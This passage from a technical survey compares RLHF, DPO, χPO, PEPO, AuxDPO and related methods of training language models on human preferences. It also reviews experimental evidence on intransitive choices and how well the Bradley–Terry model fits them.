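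Heavy-tailed rewards also undermine the case for the penalty. For such a reward, the constant Z, which is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, is infinite at every β. The objective then has no best policy, because for any policy another scores higher. Kwa and colleagues stress that the useless policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the training process determines whether a model ends up with one of them. They consider this outcome more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did for their writing-style tasks.

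If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, the best policy favours high true utility exactly as much as it would if there were no error, because the weight exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). As β falls, true utility grows without limit, provided that V has no upper bound. For example, if V and X follow normal distributions with equal variance, half of any gain in the learned reward is a gain in true utility.

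Independence between the reward model's error and the true utility V is a strong condition. Suppose that V follows a standard normal distribution and that the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses, those with V between −1 and 1. These errors have a variance of 4 and average zero at each value of V. As β falls, the best policy consists almost entirely of overrated mediocre responses, so the true utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some form of dependence explains why other researchers have measured over-optimisation with reward models that appear light-tailed.

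Their own tests covered two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched directly for token sequences with unusually high rewards. If a policy produced the best of these sequences in 1% of its outputs, its KL divergence would be 13.35 nats and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. This is reassuring for these two models, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

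Bounding the reward removes the problem because it makes Z finite. But if the true stakes are heavy-tailed, the bound introduces another error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

The theorem applies to RLHF, which can optimise a policy against any reward, but DPO's implicit reward can't have a heavy upper tail. The ratio π/π_ref averages 1 over the reference policy's responses, so at most a fraction e^(−x/β) of them can have an implicit reward above x. Both DPO and RLHF with a bounded reward can still make a rare bad response far too likely.

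### Poor coverage of rare responses

KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, so it can be small even when some ratios are large. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 1%. The response is now 10,000 times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats. A dataset of 10,000 pairs of responses to that prompt, sampled from the reference policy, would have only a 2% chance of including this response. The labels would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the increase was justified.

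*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty should use the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead. This is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. In the example it is about 50, because it squares the large ratio instead of taking its logarithm.

The chi-squared divergence also limits the reward model's average error on the new policy's responses. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by C, the average of π/π_ref over those responses, which equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε on the reference policy's responses, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most √C × ε. In the example, C is about 101, so this upper limit is about ten times ε.

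The choice of penalty affects how far the best policy can depart from the reference. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty allows the policy to make a response up to e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference. With a chi-squared term, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

Huang and colleagues build this into DPO by changing the implicit reward from β log z to β(z + log z), where z is π/π_ref. They call the method χPO. The new term z comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward can't then be computed from the policy. They also clip the difference in implicit rewards to a fixed range.

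For example, a reference policy might give a safe response half the time, each of two risky responses with probability 1 in 2,000, and a worthless response the rest of the time. The safe response has a true reward of 0.5. One risky response has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, but only the labels can show which. With 1,000 pairs, there is a 13.5% chance that neither risky response appears in the data, in which case the fitted reward may have them the wrong way round. The table gives the best policy for this mistaken reward at β = 0.05.

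| | KL penalty | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the safe response | 4% | 99% |
| Probability of the bad risky response | 96% | 0.5% |
| Average true reward | 0.02 | 0.50 |

RLHF and DPO both give the policy in the KL column, since they have the same optimum for a given fitted reward. That policy makes every response that could have appeared in the data less likely, including the safe one that labellers preferred. Raising β to 0.15 would bring the safe response back up to 94%, so a KL penalty can prevent most of this drop if the developer chooses β well. However, Huang and colleagues prove that as the dataset grows, the error shrinks far more slowly with a KL penalty than with χPO, even with the best β.

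The main theorem on χPO limits how far its average reward can fall below that of any other policy. If β is well chosen, the shortfall is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is the other policy's coverage coefficient and n is the number of records. The same guarantee therefore requires 50 times as many records for a policy with a C of 100 as for one with a C of 2. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even when a good policy is well covered.

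The guarantee assumes that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, that the reference policy generated the responses, and that the model can represent the best policy. It contains a factor of e^(2R) because the logistic curve is nearly flat for large reward gaps. It describes how the error depends on coverage, but is too loose to predict the quality of a real model.

Huang and colleagues then trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. These are its win rates against a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge:

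| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting for DPO, in the top row, the two methods perform equally well, within the margin of error. Long training and a small β harm χPO much less than DPO. Some of this advantage comes from stronger regularisation, because χPO adds a term to the penalty without reducing β, and its models stayed closer to the reference. The experiment doesn't show how DPO would perform with a β above 0.05.

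This kind of guarantee depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that without it, no method can guarantee good performance whenever the data cover a good policy well, however much data it has. Bradley–Terry assigns each response a score, so comparing a response with common alternatives also helps predict how it would fare against alternatives labellers have never seen. If preferences can be cyclic, a response that beats the common alternatives might still lose to an untested one.

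χPO also requires the reference policy to have generated the data, but developers often train on responses from other companies' models, whose probabilities they can't see. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, drop this requirement with a method called PEPO. They trace over-optimisation in both RLHF and DPO to a lack of pessimism. Both methods trust the fitted reward completely, so they will choose a response with a slightly higher estimated reward even if that estimate is much less certain.

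PEPO splits the records into separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it, after a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A response therefore remains likely only if every policy gives it a high enough probability. To generate text, PEPO draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on how well the others agree. If they disagree strongly, it may need many attempts.

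Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's error also depends only on the coverage of the policy it is compared with. But the proof treats every response as a separate item, so the bound grows with the number of possible responses. With the 10^940 possible responses of 200 tokens mentioned earlier, the bound is too large to guarantee anything, and the theorem would require more than 15,000 policies. Barla and colleagues used two or three in their main experiments and combined them token by token for speed.

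The PEPO experiments used training responses from a mixture of models, including GPT-4, and measured win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2. PEPO reached 76.1% with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. The improvement suggests that pessimism helps in practice, but the theorem can't account for it because the experiments don't meet its conditions.

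### The best policy exaggerates preferences

The KL penalty can have an unwelcome effect even if the reward is exactly right and the data cover every response. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of a over b in the best policy are the reference policy's odds multiplied by

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β),

where p is the proportion of people who prefer a. An 80% preference has odds of 4 to 1, so at β = 0.1 the best policy multiplies the reference's odds by 4^10, or about a million. The table shows how often the best policy gives a when the reference policy gives a and b equally often and no other response.

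| People who prefer a | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this, in which the model practically disregards the minority's preference. They want a policy to match people's preferences instead, so that if 80% of people prefer coffee to tea, the model suggests coffee four times as often as tea. RLHF achieves this with β = 1 and a reference policy that suggests the two equally often. If the reference policy favours tea, the trained policy inherits that bias. They prove that replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family, the f-divergences, doesn't remove this bias.

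They propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), which rewards the model for giving less likely responses. The average of this bonus over the policy's responses is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied the responses are. Maximising the reward plus the entropy gives a policy proportional to exp(r(y)), so the odds between any two responses are exactly the Bradley–Terry odds. By the algebra used to derive π*, this is equivalent to using a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that makes every possible text equally likely.

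For a language model, such a reference policy produces almost entirely gibberish. When Ziegler and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, their model wrote nonsense. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the bonus only to responses that resemble natural language. They measured the KL divergence between each trained model and the preferences implied by its reward model. Their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These results show that the method matches the reward model's preferences more closely, as intended, but not that people prefer the responses.

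Matching is a reasonable goal when the 80% and the 20% have different tastes. It is less reasonable if everyone agrees that one answer is better but each labeller makes a mistake 20% of the time, because a matching policy would then give the worse answer in one case out of five. The labels are the same in both situations, so the choice between matching and maximising depends on information that preference records don't contain.

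The exaggeration affects RLHF and DPO equally at their shared optimum, although a short training run may stop well before the odds have changed by a factor of a million. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early can reduce the bias, but object that the training target is still biased. Raising β to 1 would remove the exaggeration, but would also give the reference policy's ordering more influence over the result. In the Bayesian reading, setting β = 1 amounts to treating an 80% preference as one piece of evidence with odds of 4 to 1, and setting β = 0.1 amounts to treating it as ten independent pieces, each with those odds.

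## Mathematical results on when the two methods fail differently

RLHF and DPO reach the same policy, even if that policy is wrong, when the reward model and the policy can both take any form, the labels are unlimited and training finds the exact optimum. Real language models meet none of these conditions. Relaxing them one at a time shows where the same faulty assumption harms one method more than the other.

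### When the policy cannot express the right reward

Even a language model with billions of parameters is a restricted policy, because it uses the same parameters for a far larger number of possible responses. Making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. In DPO, this restriction applies to the reward too.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* treats every possible reward function as a point in a space with one dimension per response. The implicit rewards that a given model can produce form a surface with far fewer dimensions in that space. If the true reward is not on this surface, DPO selects the point on it that best predicts the labels, and that point depends on which pairs the labellers compared most often.

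The paper illustrates this with three responses, labelled best, middle and worst, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. People's choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and the reference policy gives each response one third of the time. The model has one parameter, θ, and gives the best, middle and worst responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. It can therefore favour the best response or the middle one, but it can't make both more likely than the worst.

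Relative to the worst response, the best response has an implicit reward of −βθ and the middle one has βθ. When labellers compare only the middle and worst responses, they choose the middle one 73% of the time, and DPO fits this perfectly with βθ = 1. But this value gives the best response an implicit reward of −1, the lowest of the three.

The reversal survives a few comparisons of the other pairs. These are the resulting policies at β = 1, with unlimited labels:

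| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| RLHF | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, middle and worst compared 20 times as often as each other pair | 16% | 55% | 29% | 0.86 |

In the last row, DPO has made the best response less likely and lowered the average reward below its starting value. A different β would not help, because the loss depends only on the product βθ. Changing β therefore changes how far the policy moves but not its direction.

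RLHF avoids this because its reward model is unrestricted here and learns the rewards 2, 1 and 0 however often labellers compare each pair. Its second stage then chooses θ to maximise the KL-regularised objective, which is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the ideal policy. Both methods find the closest fit the model can represent, but RLHF weights errors by how often the policy gives each response, while DPO weights them by how often each pair appears in the data. With an accurate reward, RLHF also can't produce a lower average reward than the reference policy, because staying at the reference is always an option and incurs no KL penalty.

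### AuxDPO

The same paper proposes a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds a separate number, δ, to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset when computing the DPO loss. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, and the developer discards them after training.

If the extra numbers δ were unrestricted, they could fit all the labels by themselves and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore steers δ towards patterns that would not change RLHF's best policy if added to the reward, at least for policies close to the reference. In the three-response example, such a pattern must give the best and middle responses the same δ. With δ = 1.5 for those two, δ = 0 for the worst and βθ = −0.5, the totals are exactly 2, 1 and 0. Every pair now fits, so how often labellers compare each pair no longer matters, and the policy moves towards the best response.

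AuxDPO matches RLHF only approximately. The theory assumes a large β, which keeps the policy near the reference. In the example, RLHF's best value of βθ is −0.53 at β = 10, close to AuxDPO's −0.5, but about −1 at β = 1. Developers often use a β of 0.1 or less, though whether a given β is large also depends on the scale of the rewards.

A second gap between theory and practice comes from AuxDPO's extra numbers, δ, one for each response and so 2n for n records. AuxDPO penalises the average of δ times the reference model's gradient for each response. A language model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, and unless those gradients are linearly dependent, only δ = 0 makes the average exactly zero. The penalty is soft, so training can still use non-zero values, but these may partly serve to fit difficult labels in place of the policy.

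AuxDPO still did well in experiments. The researchers fine-tuned three models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on either part of the test benchmark or UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They then measured how often each model ranked a correct or preferred response above a rejected one. In all twelve comparisons, AuxDPO improved on the starting model by more than DPO did. For example, after training on UltraFeedback, the smallest model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 8.2% with DPO and rose by 18.4% with AuxDPO. When Llama-3.1-8B generated answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions, its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The researchers did not compare either method with RLHF, so the results don't show whether AuxDPO gets closer to the RLHF policy, as it was designed to.

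### Which of the two models is restricted

RLHF's reward model can also be too restricted. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods in each of the four possible cases, still with unlimited labels and exact optimisation. It scores a policy by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

The three-response example can illustrate all four. Suppose labellers compare the middle and worst responses 20 times as often as either of the other two pairs, and a restricted reward model can only give rewards of −t, t and 0 to the best, middle and worst responses, respectively. The table shows the probability of each response under each method at β = 1.

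| Reward model | Policy | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 67 / 24 / 9% | 67 / 24 / 9% |
| Unrestricted | Restricted | 66 / 9 / 25% | 16 / 55 / 29% |
| Restricted | Unrestricted | 16 / 55 / 29% | 67 / 24 / 9% |
| Restricted | Restricted in the same way | 16 / 55 / 29% | 16 / 55 / 29% |

Shi and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy is too restricted. When only the reward model is too restricted, DPO does at least as well because it doesn't use a reward model.

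The methods tie again when both models are inadequate but can express the same reward gaps. The reward model then learns the same wrong reward as DPO. DPO's policy is the ideal policy for that reward, and the policy model can represent it, so RLHF's second stage finds it. RLHF's advantage in the second row therefore comes from its more capable reward model, and splitting the training into two stages would not help by itself.

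If the reward model and the policy are both inadequate and one can express more than the other, either RLHF or DPO may produce the better policy. The result depends on whether RLHF's explicit reward or DPO's implicit reward is the better guide. Shi and colleagues construct examples in both directions, so even a reward model that is strictly more flexible than the policy doesn't guarantee that RLHF does better.

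The paper also considers online DPO, which keeps collecting labels on new responses from the current policy. When the reward model and the policy share the same limits, online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO, because the new comparisons concentrate on responses the policy gives. But when only the policy is limited, online DPO in some cases does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate the RLHF objective.

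Shi and colleagues argue that in real language models the policy's task is harder than the reward model's, even though reward models are often much smaller and might therefore seem to be the weak point. One project they cite paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Their reason is that a reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy has to choose each token according to how the response is likely to turn out.

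Suppose that, after a certain opening word, the reference policy finishes the response well 10% of the time, for a reward of 2, and badly 90% of the time, for a reward of 0. At β = 1, the ideal policy scales up the probability of the opening word according to a score of log(0.1 × e² + 0.9) = 0.49. The reward model has to learn the two rewards, while the policy also has to learn this score, which depends on β and the reference policy's probabilities. A policy is therefore more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size, though this need not hold when the sizes differ.

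Shi and colleagues tested these cases by training GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to give harmless answers, using a harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was restricted, but lost when only the reward model was. It also lost when both were restricted, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. In the tests with an adequate reward model, RLHF used the classifier itself instead of a reward model learned from labels, so those results show the effect of a perfect reward rather than a good one.

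### Does Bradley–Terry error by itself harm DPO more?

These cases restrict the models but assume that people's preferences follow Bradley–Terry. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that the methods also respond differently when preferences depart from Bradley–Terry. Let γ be the largest difference between people's true preference probabilities and those of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. According to one theorem in the thesis, DPO's policy falls short of the best one by at least a multiple of γ, while RLHF's falls short by at most a multiple of γ². If γ were 0.1, γ² would be ten times smaller than γ.

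The argument doesn't support this difference. It assumes that the reward model can represent a reward very close to the right one, but not that training finds it. RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels as DPO, with the same loss. If both models are unrestricted, they learn the same score, as the equivalence result implies. A larger reward model wouldn't help with preference cycles either, because it still assigns each response a single number.

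The proof treats the misfit as if a fraction γ of the labels were coin flips. If two responses have a true reward gap of 2, people prefer the better one 88.1% of the time. With γ = 0.1, the share of labels in its favour drops to 0.9 × 88.1% + 5% = 84.3%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.68. Both DPO and RLHF's reward model learn this smaller gap.

When γ is small, the resulting harm is roughly proportional to γ² if measured by the shortfall on the KL-regularised objective, β KL(π ‖ π*), and to γ if measured by average reward alone. If β is 1 and the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the shortfall is 0.0064 at γ = 0.1 and 0.0017 at γ = 0.05, about a quarter as much. The loss in average reward is 0.076 at γ = 0.1 and half that at γ = 0.05. On either measure, the figures are the same for both methods.

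Guo also reports simulations in which RLHF did better. With the widest models, RLHF's average reward fell from 0.942 without misfit to 0.886 at γ = 0.1 and 0.841 at γ = 0.2, while DPO's fell from 0.944 to 0.824 and 0.734. If RLHF's drop in reward grew with γ², doubling γ should have roughly quadrupled it, but it rose only from 0.056 to 0.101. The drop was almost proportional to γ, as it was for DPO, so something other than the theorem probably explains RLHF's advantage.

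### Learning from a limited number of labels

With finite data, the methods can differ even if both models are flexible enough, because one may need more labels than the other to learn the same thing. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study rewards that are weighted sums of d_R features, and policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of d_P features, up to a constant. For n labels, and leaving out constants and a term for the cost of regularisation, their bounds on the loss of average reward are

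√(d_R/n) for RLHF, and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

With 100 features in each model, 10,000 labels and β = 0.1, both expressions equal 0.1. With a million labels, the RLHF expression falls to 0.01 and the DPO expression to 0.001. Reducing β to 0.01 makes the DPO expression ten times larger but doesn't affect the RLHF one. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF does better with few labels, or when the reward needs fewer features than the policy, and that DPO may do better with very many labels.

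The conclusion about the number of features is more convincing than the one about the number of labels. Shi and colleagues point out that if the reward and the policy use the same features in this kind of model, the two methods need the same number of labels, because they solve the same regression problem and reach the same policy. The different rates therefore come from how each method's bound is derived. DPO's bound uses the fact that the regularised shortfall behaves like the square of the reward error, but the same reasoning would also apply to RLHF.

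Nika and colleagues also analyse a reward that no weighted sum of the features can reproduce. If the closest weighted sum is wrong by up to ε, their bound for RLHF has an extra term of 2ε that doesn't shrink with more labels. DPO's extra term is never larger than this, and it can shrink if the developer lowers β as the dataset grows, provided the best available policy stays reasonably close to the ideal one. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that DPO has the advantage when only the reward model is restricted.

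Shi and colleagues look for a difference that remains when the reward model and the policy have the same number of features. In their example, a response has two tokens, and only k of the d features that describe the first token affect the reward. A reward model can therefore be fitted by searching for a few relevant features. This doesn't work for the ideal policy, because its score for the first token also depends on how the reference policy is likely to continue, which may involve all d features.

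The squared error of the learned reward is then at most about k log(d)/n for the reward model and at least about d/n for DPO. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, these bounds are about 69/n and 1,000/n. Ignoring constants, DPO would need roughly 14 times as many labels for the same accuracy.

Achieving this rate for the reward model requires searching over sets of features, which quickly becomes impractical. Shi and colleagues also give a bound of √(k log(d)/n) for a faster method, but it is lower than d/n only when n is below d²/(k log d), or about 14,500 in this example. The lower bound for DPO holds only when n is at least around d², or a million, so their theorem proves an advantage only for the slower search method. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method. However, they found that GPT-2 Large learned preferences more accurately as a reward model than through DPO when they reduced the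 training data from 9,000 records to 1,000.

These results help explain how a reward model could improve the policy, even though it contains no information about people's preferences beyond what was in the labels, and fitting it can only lose some. Shi and colleagues credit one answer to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy and colleagues, 2025), which attributes RLHF's advantage to a gap between generation and verification. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one. Similarly, a simple reward model may be able to recognise good responses that only a complicated policy could write. RLHF fits the simple reward model to the scarce labels, then uses it to train the complicated policy on the policy's own responses, which are unlimited. Under this explanation, RLHF has no advantage on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing one.

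### Reward models that underfit

Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF benefits because its separate reward model often underfits the preference data. When every label for a pair agrees, underfitting keeps the reward gap finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference policy.

For example, suppose a developer adds a penalty of 0.05 times the squared reward gap to the reward model's loss. For a pair with unanimous labels, the loss is then lowest at a gap of 1.63, which corresponds to an 84% probability that the preferred response wins. At β = 1, the RLHF policy multiplies the odds of the preferred response by about 5, whereas DPO without such a penalty has no finite optimum. But a finite gap can still be too large, since at β = 0.1 the same gap multiplies the odds by about 12 million.

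This difference comes from how developers train the two kinds of model. Applying the same penalty to the gap in DPO's implicit rewards would give DPO the same finite optimum as RLHF. But developers have to add this penalty deliberately, while an underfitted reward model may protect RLHF by accident.

### Responses that the data don't cover

Labels can also be missing entirely for some kinds of response. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares what each method requires of the data, assuming that preferences follow Bradley–Terry, rewards are bounded and the compared responses came from the reference policy.

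Song and colleagues define two conditions. Global coverage means that no policy the model could represent makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference, so it is easier to satisfy. They prove that global coverage is necessary to guarantee that DPO reaches the best policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF.

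RLHF measures the KL divergence on new responses from the policy, but DPO's loss involves only the responses in the dataset. Suppose that the reference policy gives A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%, and that the dataset compares A with B but never includes C. The DPO loss then depends only on the odds of A against B. A policy that gives C 99% of the time has the same loss as one that hardly ever gives it, if both give the same odds of A against B.

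RLHF would penalise the first policy heavily, because its KL divergence from the reference is about 6.8 nats. At β = 1, RLHF would choose it only if the reward model scored C about 11 points above A. That could happen, since the reward model has no labels for C either. But if the reward model's scores all lie within 4 points of each other, and A scores 1 point above B, the RLHF policy will produce C at most 3% of the time. RLHF's protection against such policies therefore comes from limits on the reward as well as from the KL penalty. DPO sets no such limit on its implicit reward, and Song and colleagues prove that its policy can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference.

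A small divergence doesn't guarantee local coverage with a useful value of C. Song and colleagues note that the worst ratio can grow exponentially with the divergence. Chi-squared regularisation addresses this weakness.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* objects that the counterexample by Song and colleagues shows only that a bad policy can have a nearly correct implicit reward on the data, not that DPO training would produce that policy. It also argues that global coverage isn't enough to make DPO safe. The three-response example has excellent coverage, since the reference policy gives each response a third of the time and no policy can more than triple that. DPO still favours the wrong response because the policy can't express the right reward.

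How a neural network generalises also matters. DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected response less likely. Song and colleagues argue that this can be desirable if neither response is very good, because the lost probability may go to a better response that isn't in the dataset. Whether it does depends on what the network has learned about the responses it has seen. If a model treated every response as unrelated to the others, DPO could just as easily increase the probability of a bad response.

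Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty measured on new responses from the policy. It needs no separate reward model or extra labels, but the language model must generate text during training. On summarising Reddit posts, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge, and stayed closer to the reference policy. It also did better than DPO on general chat benchmarks after training on UltraFeedback. Since HyPO has no separate reward model, these gains suggest that part of RLHF's advantage comes from applying the KL penalty to text the current policy writes.

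## Human judgement data and the Bradley–Terry model

How much the mathematical results matter in practice depends on whether people's choices are transitive (someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c), whether their choice probabilities have the logistic form, and whether people agree with one another. The most detailed data on these questions come from psychologists who offered people the same choices many times, usually between gambles rather than texts.

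### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cyclic preferences. He suspected that people compare options one attribute at a time and ignore small differences. Suppose a labeller gives three responses 2, 3 and 4 marks for accuracy, and 6, 4 and 2 marks for clarity. The labeller chooses by accuracy if the accuracy marks differ by more than 1, and by clarity otherwise. The first response then beats the second on clarity, the second beats the third on clarity, and the third beats the first on accuracy.

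Tversky used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, gamble e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24, and the others were evenly spaced between them. Each card showed the payoff as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to see. He expected some people to choose the higher payoff when comparing neighbouring gambles, but to notice e's better odds when comparing it with a.

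He tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. By his test, these majority preferences were significantly intransitive for five of the eight students. When he explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

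In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky kept 15 of them and designed applicants for each student based on the size of difference that student tended to ignore. Cycles appeared in 31% of the triples, compared with the 20% he would have expected from transitive preferences and random variation.

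Cycles can arise even when a person doesn't ignore small differences. Suppose a person turns the difference between two options on each attribute into an advantage for one of them, then adds up the advantages. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, such preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference. A labeller who treats one serious factual error as more than twice as bad as an error half as serious could therefore have cyclical preferences among some responses. The theorem does not show how often such responses occur together in a dataset.

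### Cyclical preferences or changing ones?

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue that most of this evidence doesn't show cyclical preferences. Their example is an academic who meets her student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and her rankings on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, so her majority choices form a cycle even though her preferences are transitive every day.

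They therefore test a weaker hypothesis, that a person has some transitive ranking at every moment but may switch between rankings. Whenever a ranking puts a above b and b above c, it also puts a above c, so the choice probabilities must satisfy

P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1.

This inequality is different from the triangle condition on log-odds. The academic's choices violate the log-odds condition but satisfy the inequality, with a total of exactly 1. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 70% of the time would violate the inequality, even though their majority choices are transitive.

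With five gambles, the inequalities for all triples describe every possible mixture of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight students violated at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly. They also report that when Iverson and Falmagne corrected Tversky's statistical test in 1985, only one of the violations he had reported remained significant.

They then ran their own experiment on 18 students, without screening anyone out. Each student chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair from three sets of five: an updated version of Tversky's set, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as film rentals. Two of the 54 datasets, both from the same student, violated the inequalities significantly. Chance alone would produce about as many violations at the 5% level.

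In simulations, their test detected 77% of alternatives drawn at random from outside the mixture model. Many of those alternatives would be far from any mixture, so the test could be much less sensitive to mild cycles. A mixture can also produce choices that look cyclical, as the academic's do. The result is good evidence that changing rankings could explain the choices, but it doesn't prove that they did.

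Other researchers disagree about how common Tversky's pattern is. According to *Risky decision making*, several attempts to replicate it failed, including Birnbaum and Gutierrez's *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007). But Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reviewed six replications and found that many individuals' majority choices were intransitive in the way Tversky's theory predicts. This finding doesn't contradict Regenwetter and colleagues' main argument, since a person whose ranking changes can also have intransitive majority choices.

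### Transitive choices that Bradley–Terry does not fit

For training a language model, it matters less whether a cycle comes from one cyclical preference or several changing rankings, because the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the academic's choices in either case. It is a special case of the mixture of rankings that Regenwetter and colleagues tested, since its random impressions rank the options on every occasion, but it allows far fewer patterns of choice.

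One student chose a over e in 3 of 20 choices, or 15% of the time. Given the student's choices between neighbouring gambles, a mixture of rankings requires a rate of at least 25%, or 5 choices out of 20, and the shortfall could easily be chance. But under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so the same choices between neighbours imply that the student should choose a over e 99.7% of the time.

The table compares the two models for all eight students. The middle column gives the p-values from Regenwetter and colleagues. The last column comes from a standard chi-squared test of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model against the proportions Tversky published. Small p-values indicate a poor fit.

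| Student | Mixture of rankings | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.25 | below 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| 7 | no violation | 0.57 |
| 8 | no violation | 0.68 |

The Bradley–Terry model fits the choices of only two of the eight students. For the first student, the best-fitting scores are nearly equal because each gamble wins about half its comparisons. The model therefore predicts that the student will choose each gamble in a pair between 44% and 56% of the time, but in four of the ten pairs the student chose one gamble at least 80% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices would learn almost nothing about the student's preferences.

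These p-values are valid only if a student's 20 choices between a pair of gambles were independent. More importantly, Tversky chose both the students and the gambles to produce cycles, so six out of eight is weak evidence about people in general. Regenwetter and colleagues did not test Bradley–Terry on their unscreened students.

A different S-shaped curve would not fit the first student's preferences either. Fang and colleagues note that every model in a broad class based on score differences implies strong transitivity, which would require a to beat e at least 85% of the time. They cite statistical tests of this property published in 2025. If preferences fail such a test, both the Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's bell-curve model are wrong for those preferences.

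### What people judge when they compare behaviour

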